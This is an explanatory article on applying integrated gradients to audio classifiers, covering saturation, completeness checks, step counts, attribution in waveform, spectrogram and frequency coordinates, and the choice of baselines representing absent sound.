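# Integrated gradients in audio models: sensitivity to baselines and validation by ablation

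## Audio classifiers, gradients and the integrated gradients method

An audio classifier takes a recording and returns labels for the sounds in it. Suppose it returns "dog" for a ten-second clip recorded in a kitchen. The label doesn't show which part of the recording produced it. A bark near the start is the obvious candidate, but the classifier could also have relied on the room's echo, or on a hum present in most of the dog recordings in its training data.

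Integrated gradients (IG) is an attribution method, which means it gives each input feature a number (the attribution) for that feature's share in the model's output on that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) later applied it to sound in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*. They trained a classifier on ten household sounds, including "dog", gave it synthetic ten-second clips with one to three sounds in each, and used IG to find when each sound occurred. Their set-up is the running example here.

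### From waveform to score

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. At the 32,000 samples per second that Dumpis and Virtanen used, ten seconds of sound make 320,000 samples. A neural network can take these directly, but more often its input is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *PANNs*, trained several networks that take samples directly on AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 sound labels. The best of these networks reached a mean average precision (a ranking score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.389, while CNN14, a 14-layer network that starts from a spectrogram, reached 0.431.

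Making one begins with the short-time Fourier transform. The program cuts the waveform $x$ into short overlapping frames, fades each frame in and out with a window $w$, and measures how much of each frequency the frame contains:

$$X[t,k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+tH]\; w[n]\; e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Here $t$ is the frame index, $k$ is the frequency index, $N$ is the length of a frame and $H$ is the distance between the starts of consecutive frames. Kong and colleagues set $N = 1024$ and $H = 320$, so at 32,000 samples per second a frame lasts 32 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. Most samples therefore fall into three or four frames. The squared magnitude $|X[t,k]|^2$ is the energy at frequency $k$ in frame $t$. Taking the magnitude discards the phase, the point in its cycle at which each sine wave starts. Some systems do little further processing. In *A Framework for Evaluating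 Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) study the detection of faulty machines from their sound and feed their network the magnitudes $|X[t,k]|$ without squaring them.

Most sound taggers go two steps further. They add up the energies in overlapping triangular bands that lie evenly on the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch, so that the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Then they take the logarithm. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) has the formula, which in slightly different letters is

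$$S[t,b] = \log\Big(\sum_k |X[t,k]|^2\, M_b[k] + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $M_b$ is the filter for band $b$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The result is the log-mel spectrogram. For the ten-second clip in CNN14 it has 1,001 frames and 64 bands, or 64,064 numbers, about a fifth as many as the waveform.

The constant $\varepsilon$ matters a good deal for IG. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so every system needs a floor, and the floor determines which number represents silence. That number differs between systems. By default, librosa, a Python library for audio analysis, treats any power below $10^{-10}$ as $10^{-10}$, which puts silence at −100 decibels. By default it also raises any value more than 80 decibels below the loudest point of the clip to that limit, so silent parts come out at −90 if the loudest point is at −10, and at −70 if it is at +10. Keras' *Gemma4AudioConverter*,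 the component that prepares sound for Google's Gemma 4 models, has a floor of $10^{-5}$, or −50 decibels in the same units.

Many pipelines then normalise the spectrogram, shifting and scaling it to a range in which the network trains well. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer is a network that cuts the spectrogram into small patches and relates them to one another by attention. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) normalises the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the dataset. The public implementation in Hugging Face's *Audio Spectrogram Transformer* does this with AudioSet's mean of about −4.27 and standard deviation of about 4.57. After the shift, a zero in the spectrogram represents the average AudioSet value rather than silence.

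The network's last linear layer produces one unbounded number per label, the logit, and a sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps each logit to a probability between 0 and 1. Each label has its own sigmoid, so "dog" and "speech" can both score high on one clip. Users of IG must choose whether to explain the logit or the probability. Hugging Face's version of the transformer returns logits, whereas Dumpis and Virtanen attributed the sigmoid scores, and only for labels scoring above 0.5. Below, $F(x)$ means the chosen output as a function of the input $x$.

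### The plain gradient and why it fails

The gradient is a natural first choice for attribution. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the "dog" score changes as feature $i$ changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. This works very well for a linear model $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, because the gradient is the coefficient $w_i$ and the products $w_i x_i$ add up exactly to the output. A deep network isn't linear, so its gradient at $x$ describes only how the score changes near $x$.

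Sundararajan and colleagues make the trouble visible with a function of one variable:

$$F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

As an audio example, let $x$ be the strength of a bark. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however strong the bark becomes. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the feature value. Both measures therefore attribute none of the score to the bark, even though removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

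This is called saturation, and in a real classifier the final sigmoid alone is enough to cause it. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. At a logit of 0 the slope is 0.25. At a logit of 6 the probability is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. So the more confident the classifier is that it hears a dog, the smaller the gradient of the probability, even though these are the clips with the clearest evidence. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the sigmoid's saturation, but the layers before it can saturate too, as the toy function above does without a sigmoid.

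### The integrated gradients formula

The way out is to look at gradients elsewhere as well as at the input. IG starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, which is meant to represent the absence of signal, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\; d\alpha$$

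The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the intermediate input at each value of $\alpha$. These intermediate inputs form the integration path. If the features are waveform samples and the baseline is silence, the path is the same clip with the volume turned up evenly from zero to full. The derivative is the ordinary gradient at the intermediate input. Its integral over $\alpha$ is the average gradient along the path, which measures the output's average sensitivity to feature $i$. The attribution is this average multiplied by $(x_i - x_i')$, the feature's total change from the baseline.

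For the saturated function with baseline 0 and input 2, the intermediate input is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 in the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 in the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that, with a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ prevents black or nearly black pixels from standing out on an image's attribution map, however much the network depends on them. Waveforms have a similar problem. A 500 Hz tone passes through zero a thousand times a second, and with silence as the baseline, a sample that is exactly zero gets zero attribution even in the middle of a bark. Single samples are therefore a poor unit for interpreting attributions. Dumpis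 and Virtanen averaged the absolute attributions over stretches of 100 milliseconds, or 3,200 samples. This bridges the gaps, but taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the formula by its properties. They could not tell from experiments alone whether a strange attribution came from the method or the model, so they listed the properties any attribution method should have and designed theirs to have them.

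Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof is short. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the score at stage $\alpha$ of the path. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ is the sum over all features of the gradient times $(x_i - x_i')$. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the right-hand side, and integrating feature by feature gives the attributions on the left. What the total amounts to depends on the output chosen. If silence has a "dog" logit of −4 and the clip has one of 6, the attributions of the logit add up to 10, and those of the probability to about 0.98. (Taking absolute values, as above, gives up completeness.)

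Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the bark example. IG always satisfies it because every other feature has $(x_i - x_i') = 0$, and so the whole difference in output is attributed to the feature that differs.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions, however differently somebody has built them. This may sound too obvious to state, but some popular methods fail it. The example in the 2017 paper is a pair of small networks,

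$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A little case-checking shows that $f$ and $g$ always agree. At the input $(3, 1)$ both give 1, and at the baseline $(0, 0)$ both give 0. Along the path $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ the output stays at 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$; from there on the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. So IG gives $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to $x_1$ and $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$ to $x_2$, for either network, and the two numbers add up to 1 as they should. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which comes up again below, gives the two networks different attributions.

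Paths other than the straight line from baseline to input also satisfy these properties. The choice of path changes the scores, as Kim and Lee (2026) stress for images in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*.

### Approximating the integral, and checking it

Nobody can solve the integral for a real network on paper, so programs replace it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced steps:

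$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. Dumpis and Virtanen used 50 steps for each detected label, so a clip with three detected sounds took 150 gradient computations.

Completeness can be used to test whether $m$ is large enough. The exact attributions must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which can be computed with two runs of the classifier. The completeness gap is the absolute difference between this value and the sum of the approximate attributions. For the saturated function with baseline 0, input 2 and $m = 5$, the gradients are computed at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the first two points lie on the slope, so the approximate attribution is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. The true value is 1, so the gap is 0.2.

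| Steps $m$ | Approximate attribution | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so it fails in the same way as the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of its target, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise checking the gap between the sum and its target, and raising $m$ if it is too wide. Dumpis and Virtanen do not report this gap for their 50 steps, so it is hard to know how close their attributions are to the exact integral.

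A wide completeness gap proves that something is wrong, but a narrow one is weaker evidence that the attributions are right, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. For example, if $F$ is the saturated function, then $F(x_1) - F(x_2)$ has exact attributions of 1 and −1 at the input $(2, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. With one step, the approximation gives 0 and 0, yet the completeness gap is zero. A waveform has 320,000 attributions of both signs, so errors can easily cancel in the same way. It is safer to also double $m$ and check whether the attribution map still changes.

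The check also does not show whether the baseline was sensible, because completeness holds for every baseline, each with its own total to which the attributions sum.

### What a baseline has to be

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline is an input that represents this absence.

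One desirable property of a baseline is a near-zero score for the class being explained. If the classifier gives silence a "dog" probability of 0.01 and the clip 0.95, the attributions add up to 0.94 and can reasonably be read as a breakdown of the clip's "dog" score. If silence already gets 0.30, they add up to 0.65, and the remaining 0.30 is not attributed to any part of the clip.

A near-zero score is not enough to make a good baseline. A picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" falls to zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. The baseline should therefore also convey a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a black image for image networks, though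 it acknowledges that an image of pure noise contains no objects either. For text, it uses a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, because training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words.

They give no recommendation for sound. Dumpis and Virtanen used a waveform of zeros and Buck and colleagues a spectrogram of zeros, and both describe their choice as the absence of sound. Both choices are defensible for their inputs, but the floor and the normalisation above suggest that a zero in one representation need not be a zero in another, and different baselines give different scores. The two requirements can also conflict when a classifier has "silence" among its labels, because a silent clip is the clearest absence of signal but presumably gets a high score for that label.

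### The methods that experiments compare with IG

Experiments on IG often compare it with five other methods. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of one convolutional layer by the gradients of the class score and sums them into a heat map, which is coarse because such layers have far fewer cells than the spectrogram. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network to the input features, dividing it at each layer among the units below by a fixed rule. Occlusion covers one patch of the spectrogram at a time, typically with a constant value, and records how much the output changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input and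 takes the attributions from that model.

Some of these methods need adjusting for a given audio model. Grad-CAM requires convolutional layers, so *XSQ-AST* (2026), which looks for artefacts in synthetic speech with a model built on the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, averages gradients across the last transformer layer instead. SmoothGrad needs a noise level, and Goh and colleagues note that too little noise leaves the map as noisy as before, while too much makes it irrelevant. Occlusion needs no gradients, only one run of the classifier per patch, but Buck and colleagues warn that its results depend on the patch size. LIME can have the same problem as the plain gradient because, as Sundararajan and colleagues object, the neighbourhood it explores is not guaranteed to extend beyond the flat part of the function.

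## Attributing to waveforms, spectrograms and internal features

Dumpis and Virtanen trained their classifier on log-mel spectrograms but computed attributions for the 320,000 samples of the waveform. They could do this because every step from waveform to spectrogram is differentiable. Windowing, the Fourier transform and the mel filters only multiply and add, squaring the magnitude is smooth, and the constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the slope of the logarithm finite. The chain rule therefore carries the gradient of the "dog" score back through the network to the spectrogram, and then to the samples. The program must compute the spectrogram as part of the model, because the gradient can't pass back through a spectrogram loaded from disk.

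It is also legitimate to stop at the spectrogram. The 64,064 spectrogram values then become the features, the baseline becomes a spectrogram, and each score belongs to one band in one frame. This map is easier to look at, but it isn't just a redrawing of the sample scores, because the logarithm makes the straight path between two spectrograms differ from the one between their waveforms.

HuBERT and wav2vec2 are speech models that take raw samples, so there is no spectrogram inside them to score. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan et al., 2024) used HuBERT to detect Parkinson's disease and found waveform explanations hard to read by eye. It computed the short-time Fourier transform of each recording and placed the inverse transform in front of the model. The inverse transform turns the spectrogram back into samples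 using the original recording's phase. Together, the inverse transform and HuBERT take a spectrogram as input, so IG can score its bins without retraining.

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) did the same with wav2vec2 in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, a study of how far attributions agree between training runs. They also computed attributions for the output of the feature extractor, the stack of convolutions at the start of wav2vec2 that turns the samples into one vector every 20 milliseconds. The rest of the model can be treated as a separate network that takes those vectors as input. For a baseline, Shen and colleagues converted a silent waveform into each representation. The path therefore always starts at silence and ends at the recording, so the exact attributions have the same total in all three representations and differ only in how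 that total is divided.

### One tone in two coordinate systems

Four samples are enough to see this. Let $x = (0, 1, 0, -1)$, numbered from 0 to 3, be one cycle of a tone, and let the model be

$$F(x) = \frac{x_1 - x_3}{2}$$

The output is 1 for the tone and 0 for the silent baseline. The gradient is $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ everywhere on the path between them, so the samples' attributions are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

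The discrete Fourier transform of the same four numbers, without a window, is $X = (0, -2i, 0, 2i)$. Bins 1 and 3 are a conjugate pair, meaning that their real parts are equal and their imaginary parts opposite. Every real signal produces such pairs, and both members describe the same frequency. Written in terms of the bins, the model is

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{Im}\,X[3] - \mathrm{Im}\,X[1]}{4}$$

Bin 1 gets $(-2) \times (-0.25) = 0.5$ and bin 3 gets $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. These scores happen to match those of the samples, but the two bins are a conjugate pair, so a single frequency now has the whole score of 1. The difference is clearer in a longer tone. If the clip has a thousand cycles and $F$ averages over them, two thousand samples score 0.0005 each, while one conjugate pair still has the whole score of 1.

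The same happens under any invertible linear transform. Let $z = Tx$ be the new coordinates and $x = Az$ the way back. A straight line in $z$ becomes a straight line in $x$ with the same end points, so the model receives exactly the same intermediate inputs. If $\bar g_n$ is the average gradient for sample $n$ along that line, the score of the new feature $k$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = (z_k - z_k') \sum_n A_{nk}\, \bar g_n$$

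The total is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its average gradient. A linear change of coordinates preserves this sum but not the separate products. So we can't use IG to measure how much one part of a sound contributes to the "dog" score until we have chosen how to divide the sound into parts. Completeness can't determine which division to use, because both sets of scores above are complete.

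### Signs, sums and absolute values

In the example both non-zero samples score positively. Real sample scores usually alternate in sign, often within a single cycle of the sound. With a silent baseline, a sample's score is its value times its average gradient, and both of these swing between positive and negative. Suppose that the sound is a pure tone and that the average gradient oscillates at the same frequency but runs ahead of it by an angle $\delta$. At phase $\theta$ of the tone the score is proportional to

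$$\sin\theta\,\sin(\theta+\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos\delta - \cos(2\theta+\delta)\big]$$

This is a constant plus an oscillation at twice the tone's frequency. With $\delta = 0$, the score never falls below zero. With $\delta = 60°$, it swings between −0.25 and 0.75 around a mean of 0.25, and with $\delta = 90°$, the positive and negative halves cancel.

Mixing sounds adds to the alternation. Each sample in the kitchen recording is the sum of the bark, the hum and the echo, so even an average gradient that follows the bark perfectly also multiplies the hum. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) contrasts this with photographs, where a near object hides the one behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object. A negative value in the middle of a bark may be only the trough of such an oscillation, although Dumpis and Virtanen are arithmetically correct to describe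 negative values as contributions that suppress the class.

People therefore combine scores over stretches of time, and how they do it matters a great deal. In an invented example with four samples per window, window A has the scores 0.30, −0.28, 0.31 and −0.29, and window B has 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05.

| Window | Sum | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.295 |
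| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Summing preserves completeness, so the two sums add up to 0.24, as the eight scores do. It also cancels the alternation, and B comes out five times as important as A. Averaging over windows of equal length gives smaller values in the same proportion, and multiplying them by the window length recovers the sums. Taking absolute values before summing reverses the ranking. The absolute values add up to 1.38, which is not a difference between any two outputs of the model, and they are largest in loud, rapidly alternating stretches, even when these have no net effect. However, a signed sum can hide opposing effects in a window, where one sound raises the model's output and another lowers it by as much. Anyone who needs an unsigned map can sum first and then take the absolute value of each window's sum, which at least lets the alternation within each cycle cancel.

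Shen and colleagues kept the signs of the scores and summed them within 20-millisecond frames. For whole words, they took the mean across frames so that long words would not dominate. Means over words of unequal length do not add up to the total score, and they can rank words differently than sums do. A 10-frame word with a total of 0.2 has a mean of 0.02 per frame, while a 30-frame word with a total of 0.3 has a mean of 0.01. Shen and colleagues also discarded the stretches between words, along with any scores there.

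### Carrying attributions into the frequency domain

For a waveform model, the alternative to averaging over time is to attribute the output to frequencies. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) insert a frequency transform and its inverse before the first layer. The two cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but an attribution method can score the frequencies between them. For IG, they treat the real and imaginary parts of each frequency bin as separate features, with zero as the baseline, and add the two scores.

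When sample scores $R_n$ already exist, a formula converts them without another pass through the network. With the transform scaled as in the example above, it is

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{N}\sum_{n} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\Big)\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

where $r_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are the magnitude and phase of bin $k$. For IG with a silent baseline, $R_n/x_n$ is the average gradient, and for the four-sample tone the formula returns 0.5 for bins 1 and 3, as before. It has a weak point at samples that are exactly zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set 0/0 to 0 there, which drops the gradient at those samples. The total survives this, but single bins can come out wrong, so for IG it is safer to attach the inverse transform and compute the gradients directly.

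They tested the idea on artificial signals of 2,560 samples, training a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present. It was over 99% accurate, so the right attributions were known. With the ordinary Fourier transform, the informative frequencies received 94% of all positive attribution when the noise was weak and 80% when it was strong. With a short-time transform and weak noise, they received only 36% for windows a tenth of the signal long, and 80% for windows half its length. Shorter windows show more precisely when a frequency occurs, but less precisely which frequency it is. In CNN14's 32-millisecond frames, neighbouring frequency bins are about 31 Hz apart, so a map on that grid cannot cleanly separate two hums 20 Hz apart. The experiment is a good test of the transform but hardly tests IG, because the network was nearly linear and IG, LRP and the gradient times the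 input therefore all gave identical shares.

Overlapping frames introduce another choice, because each sample belongs to several frames and more than one inverse transform reconstructs the waveform exactly. If two overlapping windows weight a sample by 0.50 and 0.87, one inverse that Vielhaben and colleagues describe splits the sample's score between the frames in proportion to the weights, about 37% to 63%. The other uses the squared weights and splits it 25% to 75%. The total is the same, but the map shifts slightly in time. For scores that match the waveform's frame by frame, Vielhaben and colleagues recommend rectangular windows without overlap.

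Kechris and colleagues generalise the device under the name cross-domain integrated gradients. Their definition covers any invertible, differentiable transform $T$, including those with complex values:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{\partial (F \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - z_k')\right] d\alpha$$

The factor of 2 and the real part come from the rules for complex derivatives, and the result equals the sum of the scores for the real and imaginary parts. They show that their method is equivalent to the virtual inspection layer for the discrete Fourier transform. Their definition is broader because it also allows nonlinear transforms such as the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the spectrum and transforms it back. Completeness still holds for these transforms, but the integration path is no longer straight in the waveform, which is another reason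 the scores differ.

A small network with a known mechanism illustrates the benefit. It has a low-pass and a high-pass filter, each followed by a ReLU and an average, and it separates tones near 1 Hz from tones near 4 Hz. IG on the samples highlights points at regular intervals, which makes it hard to tell what the network does. IG on the frequencies assigns all of the attribution to the tone's frequency. For one filter with gain $b$ and a tone of amplitude $a$, Kechris and colleagues prove that this score is $ab/\pi$, so the map reproduces the filter's frequency response. They also warn that a badly chosen transform still yields clean-looking maps, which may mislead.

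Sine waves are better suited to steady sounds than to clicks. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2024) computes IG on wavelet coefficients instead. Each wavelet is a short pulse at a particular time and scale (width), so a few of them can represent a sudden burst of sound. The discrete wavelet transform is linear and invertible, so the rule for linear coordinates applies to it unchanged.

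Other methods find the important frequencies by masking parts of the spectrum. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) criticises one of them, FreqRISE, for needing many runs of the model and often producing noisy maps. Another, FLEXtime, avoids both problems by learning a mask over frequency bands, but it gives no information about time.

### Waveform and spectrogram classifiers compared

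The comparisons so far changed the coordinates but kept the model fixed. If separate models are trained on waveforms and on spectrograms, the maps can differ because the models do. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, trained two such models on UrbanSound8k, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of ten types of city sound, which they cut into about 38,000 one-second pieces at 16,000 samples per second. The waveform network, 1DCNN, has four convolutional layers. The spectrogram network, YAMNet, has 13 and takes a log-mel spectrogram of 64 bands and 20 frames. The attributions use LRP rather than IG, and a virtual inspection layer moves the waveform network's scores onto the mel grid.

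In ten-fold cross-validation the networks were about equally accurate, at 54.9% for 1DCNN and 53.5% for YAMNet, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 8.4 points. The attributions were much less alike. For each class, Frommholz and colleagues averaged the position of the frequency band with the most relevance, as LRP scores are called:

| Class | 1DCNN | YAMNet |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 1,414 Hz | 528 Hz |
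| Car horn | 791 Hz | 201 Hz |
| Dog bark | 680 Hz | 393 Hz |
| Children playing | 528 Hz | 482 Hz |
| Air conditioner | 201 Hz | 273 Hz |

YAMNet's maps were also nearly as similar between classes (mean cosine similarity 0.584) as within them (0.593). The waveform network's maps separated the classes better. In one recording with several barks, YAMNet's relevance marked each bark, while 1DCNN's fell mostly on the first.

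Frommholz and colleagues also tested the models without LRP, by altering the sounds themselves. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for 1DCNN and 18.2 for YAMNet (the paper gives the filter's cut-off as 3,000 Hz in one place and 300 Hz in another). A low-pass filter lowered it by 3.9 points for 1DCNN and 8.5 for YAMNet, and shifting the pitch of sirens by seven semitones lowered it by 9.7 and 25.0. They conclude that YAMNet relies more on pitch, which the siren result supports.

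It is less clear that the input representation is the cause, since the two networks also differ in depth and design. In the frequency table, the two networks' most relevant bands for air conditioners are close together, yet 1DCNN recognised 89% of these sounds and YAMNet 40%, so a similar focus need not mean similar behaviour. The two sets of maps share their axes, but YAMNet's scores are for logarithmic energies and 1DCNN's are for a linear transform of the waveform.

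Vielhaben and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the input format. They trained two networks of the same type to tell male from female speakers, one on waveforms and one on the magnitudes of the Fourier transform. The average correlation between the two networks' frequency maps, again from LRP, was 0.43. The waveform network relied on the fundamental frequency of the voice and the first one or two harmonics above it, while the Fourier network relied mostly on the fundamental. Two networks trained on the same input might also disagree somewhat, and comparing them would show how low 0.43 is.

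### What the maps can reveal

An attribution map that scores each sample separately may not show a property that spans many samples. *AudioMNIST* (2018) reports that networks recognising spoken digits from waveforms based their decisions on a fairly small fraction of the samples, and suggests that they may use the envelope, the waveform's overall outline. Sample scores alone cannot confirm this, because the envelope spans many samples.

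Background noise is a similar case. Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the recordings of "zero" in a training set of spoken digits. The trained network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. In the time domain, the only sign of this was some relevance before and after the spoken word, while in the frequency domain the relevance lay between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was. If a model recognises dog recordings by a background hum, a frequency map is the place to look for it.

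IG maps can be hard for people to interpret even when they are computed on spectrograms, as in Mancini and colleagues' study. The maps there emphasised high frequencies, perhaps because of particular speech sounds. A second classifier trained only on the maps separated patients from healthy speakers with 89% accuracy, against 82% for one trained on the original spectrograms, possibly because the maps already contained traces of the first model's decision.

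Spectrogram attributions can easily hide a model's dependence on phase. Shifting the four-sample tone by a quarter of a cycle, to $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, leaves the magnitudes of its bins unchanged but lowers $F$ from 1 to 0, so $F$ depends on phase. Attributing through an inverse transform that holds the original phase fixed still gives the entire score to the magnitude, and the map looks as if $F$ responded to the tone's energy. Scoring the real and imaginary parts separately keeps some phase information, since the imaginary part gets the entire score in the original example. But the split between the two parts changes with when the clip starts, and adding their scores, as is usual, removes it. Shifting the phase and running the model again is a more direct check. This matters less for a log-mel classifier such as CNN14, because its front end discards the phase within each frame, though overlapping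 frames preserve some of it indirectly.

Attributing to the vectors from wav2vec2's feature extractor gives the least acoustic detail. Summing the scores within each vector shows which 20 milliseconds mattered, but the vector's entries do not correspond to known frequencies. Points on the straight line between the vectors for silence and those for a recording may also be inputs to the later layers that no waveform could produce.

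## What can stand for absent sound

A classifier needs a value at every position in its input. CNN14 requires 64,064 spectrogram values for a ten-second clip, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer requires 131,072 (1,024 frames of 128 bands). Removing the bark from the kitchen recording therefore means replacing it with other values. IG needs replacement values for the whole clip, which are called the baseline. Methods that mask parts of an input need them only for the masked parts, and these values are called the fill.

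Whether the replacement counts as absent sound depends on what "absent" means. It can mean that the replacement has no acoustic energy, which is a property of the sound alone. It can mean that the replacement carries no information about the class, so that it does not change the odds that a dog is present. Or it can mean that the replacement is neutral for the model, so that the outputs of one particular trained network favour no label.

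An input can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A steady hiss has plenty of energy but carries almost no information about dogs. Silence has no energy, but ten seconds of it rule out a bark, and in a stethoscope recording it would be alarming. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a study of image classifiers, gives a similar medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement in a model that has learned that low values are dangerous. A network can also respond strongly to an input that carries no information, because its training data contained nothing similar.

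### From digital silence to other recordings

A waveform of zeros is digital silence. Edited clips can contain it, but microphones in real rooms don't produce it because there is always some background or electronic noise. A log-mel front end maps this waveform to its floor value everywhere, so a spectrogram filled with that value usually represents the same sound. With librosa's default settings it may not, because the floor depends on the loudest point of the clip. Filling only part of a spectrogram with the floor value makes some frequencies cut out and return abruptly, and these edges are themselves acoustic events.

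The average spectrum replaces a changing sound with its mean level at each frequency, held constant over time. If the average comes from the clip itself, the result is a drone with the clip's tone colour. This removes the rhythm of the barking, but the balance of frequencies still carries some information about the dog. Averaging over the whole training set removes most of that information and produces a featureless roar.

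The average also depends on the scale on which it is computed. Suppose one frequency bin has a magnitude of 1 during a one-second bark and 0.01 for the other nine seconds. The mean magnitude is 0.109, or about −19 decibels relative to the bark. The mean of the decibel values is −36, which is 17 decibels lower.

Noise comes in several kinds. White noise is a hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, and noise shaped to a clip's spectrum sounds more like wind or surf. Filling a log spectrogram with random values, as one might fill an image with random pixels, gives neighbouring cells levels that differ by tens of decibels, which would sound like a sputter of short bursts at random pitches. Sturmfels and colleagues also try Gaussian noise centred on the original image. The audio equivalent is the recording with noise added, and the bark is still plainly audible if that noise is weak.

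Blurred baselines are popular for images because a blurred photograph looks like one with information missing. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that they favour pixels that differ from their neighbours, since blurring hardly changes the rest. For sound, the effect depends on whether the spectrogram or the waveform is blurred. Smoothing a spectrogram turns a bark into a soft whoosh at the same moment, with its sharp start and separate harmonics smeared out. Smoothing a waveform acts as a low-pass filter, so the clip sounds as if it came through a wall. A moving average over one millisecond removes a 1,000 Hz tone completely and reduces a 500 Hz tone to 64% of its amplitude, but a 50 Hz hum keeps 99.6% of its amplitude. If the classifier recognises dog recordings by their hum, the baseline still contains nearly all of the evidence.

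Another real recording has the advantage of resembling the training data. The ideal one would be the same kitchen at the same moment without the dog. With synthetic clips like those of Dumpis and Virtanen, this can be made by mixing the clip again without the bark. For ordinary recordings, people have to use some other clip, which brings its own sounds. A single clip containing speech is a strange representation of absence, and Sturmfels and colleagues describe using many training examples instead, one at a time, and averaging the resulting attributions. Mixing the examples into one baseline would not be equivalent, because the average of 100 unrelated waveforms of similar loudness is a faint babble about 20 decibels below any one of them.

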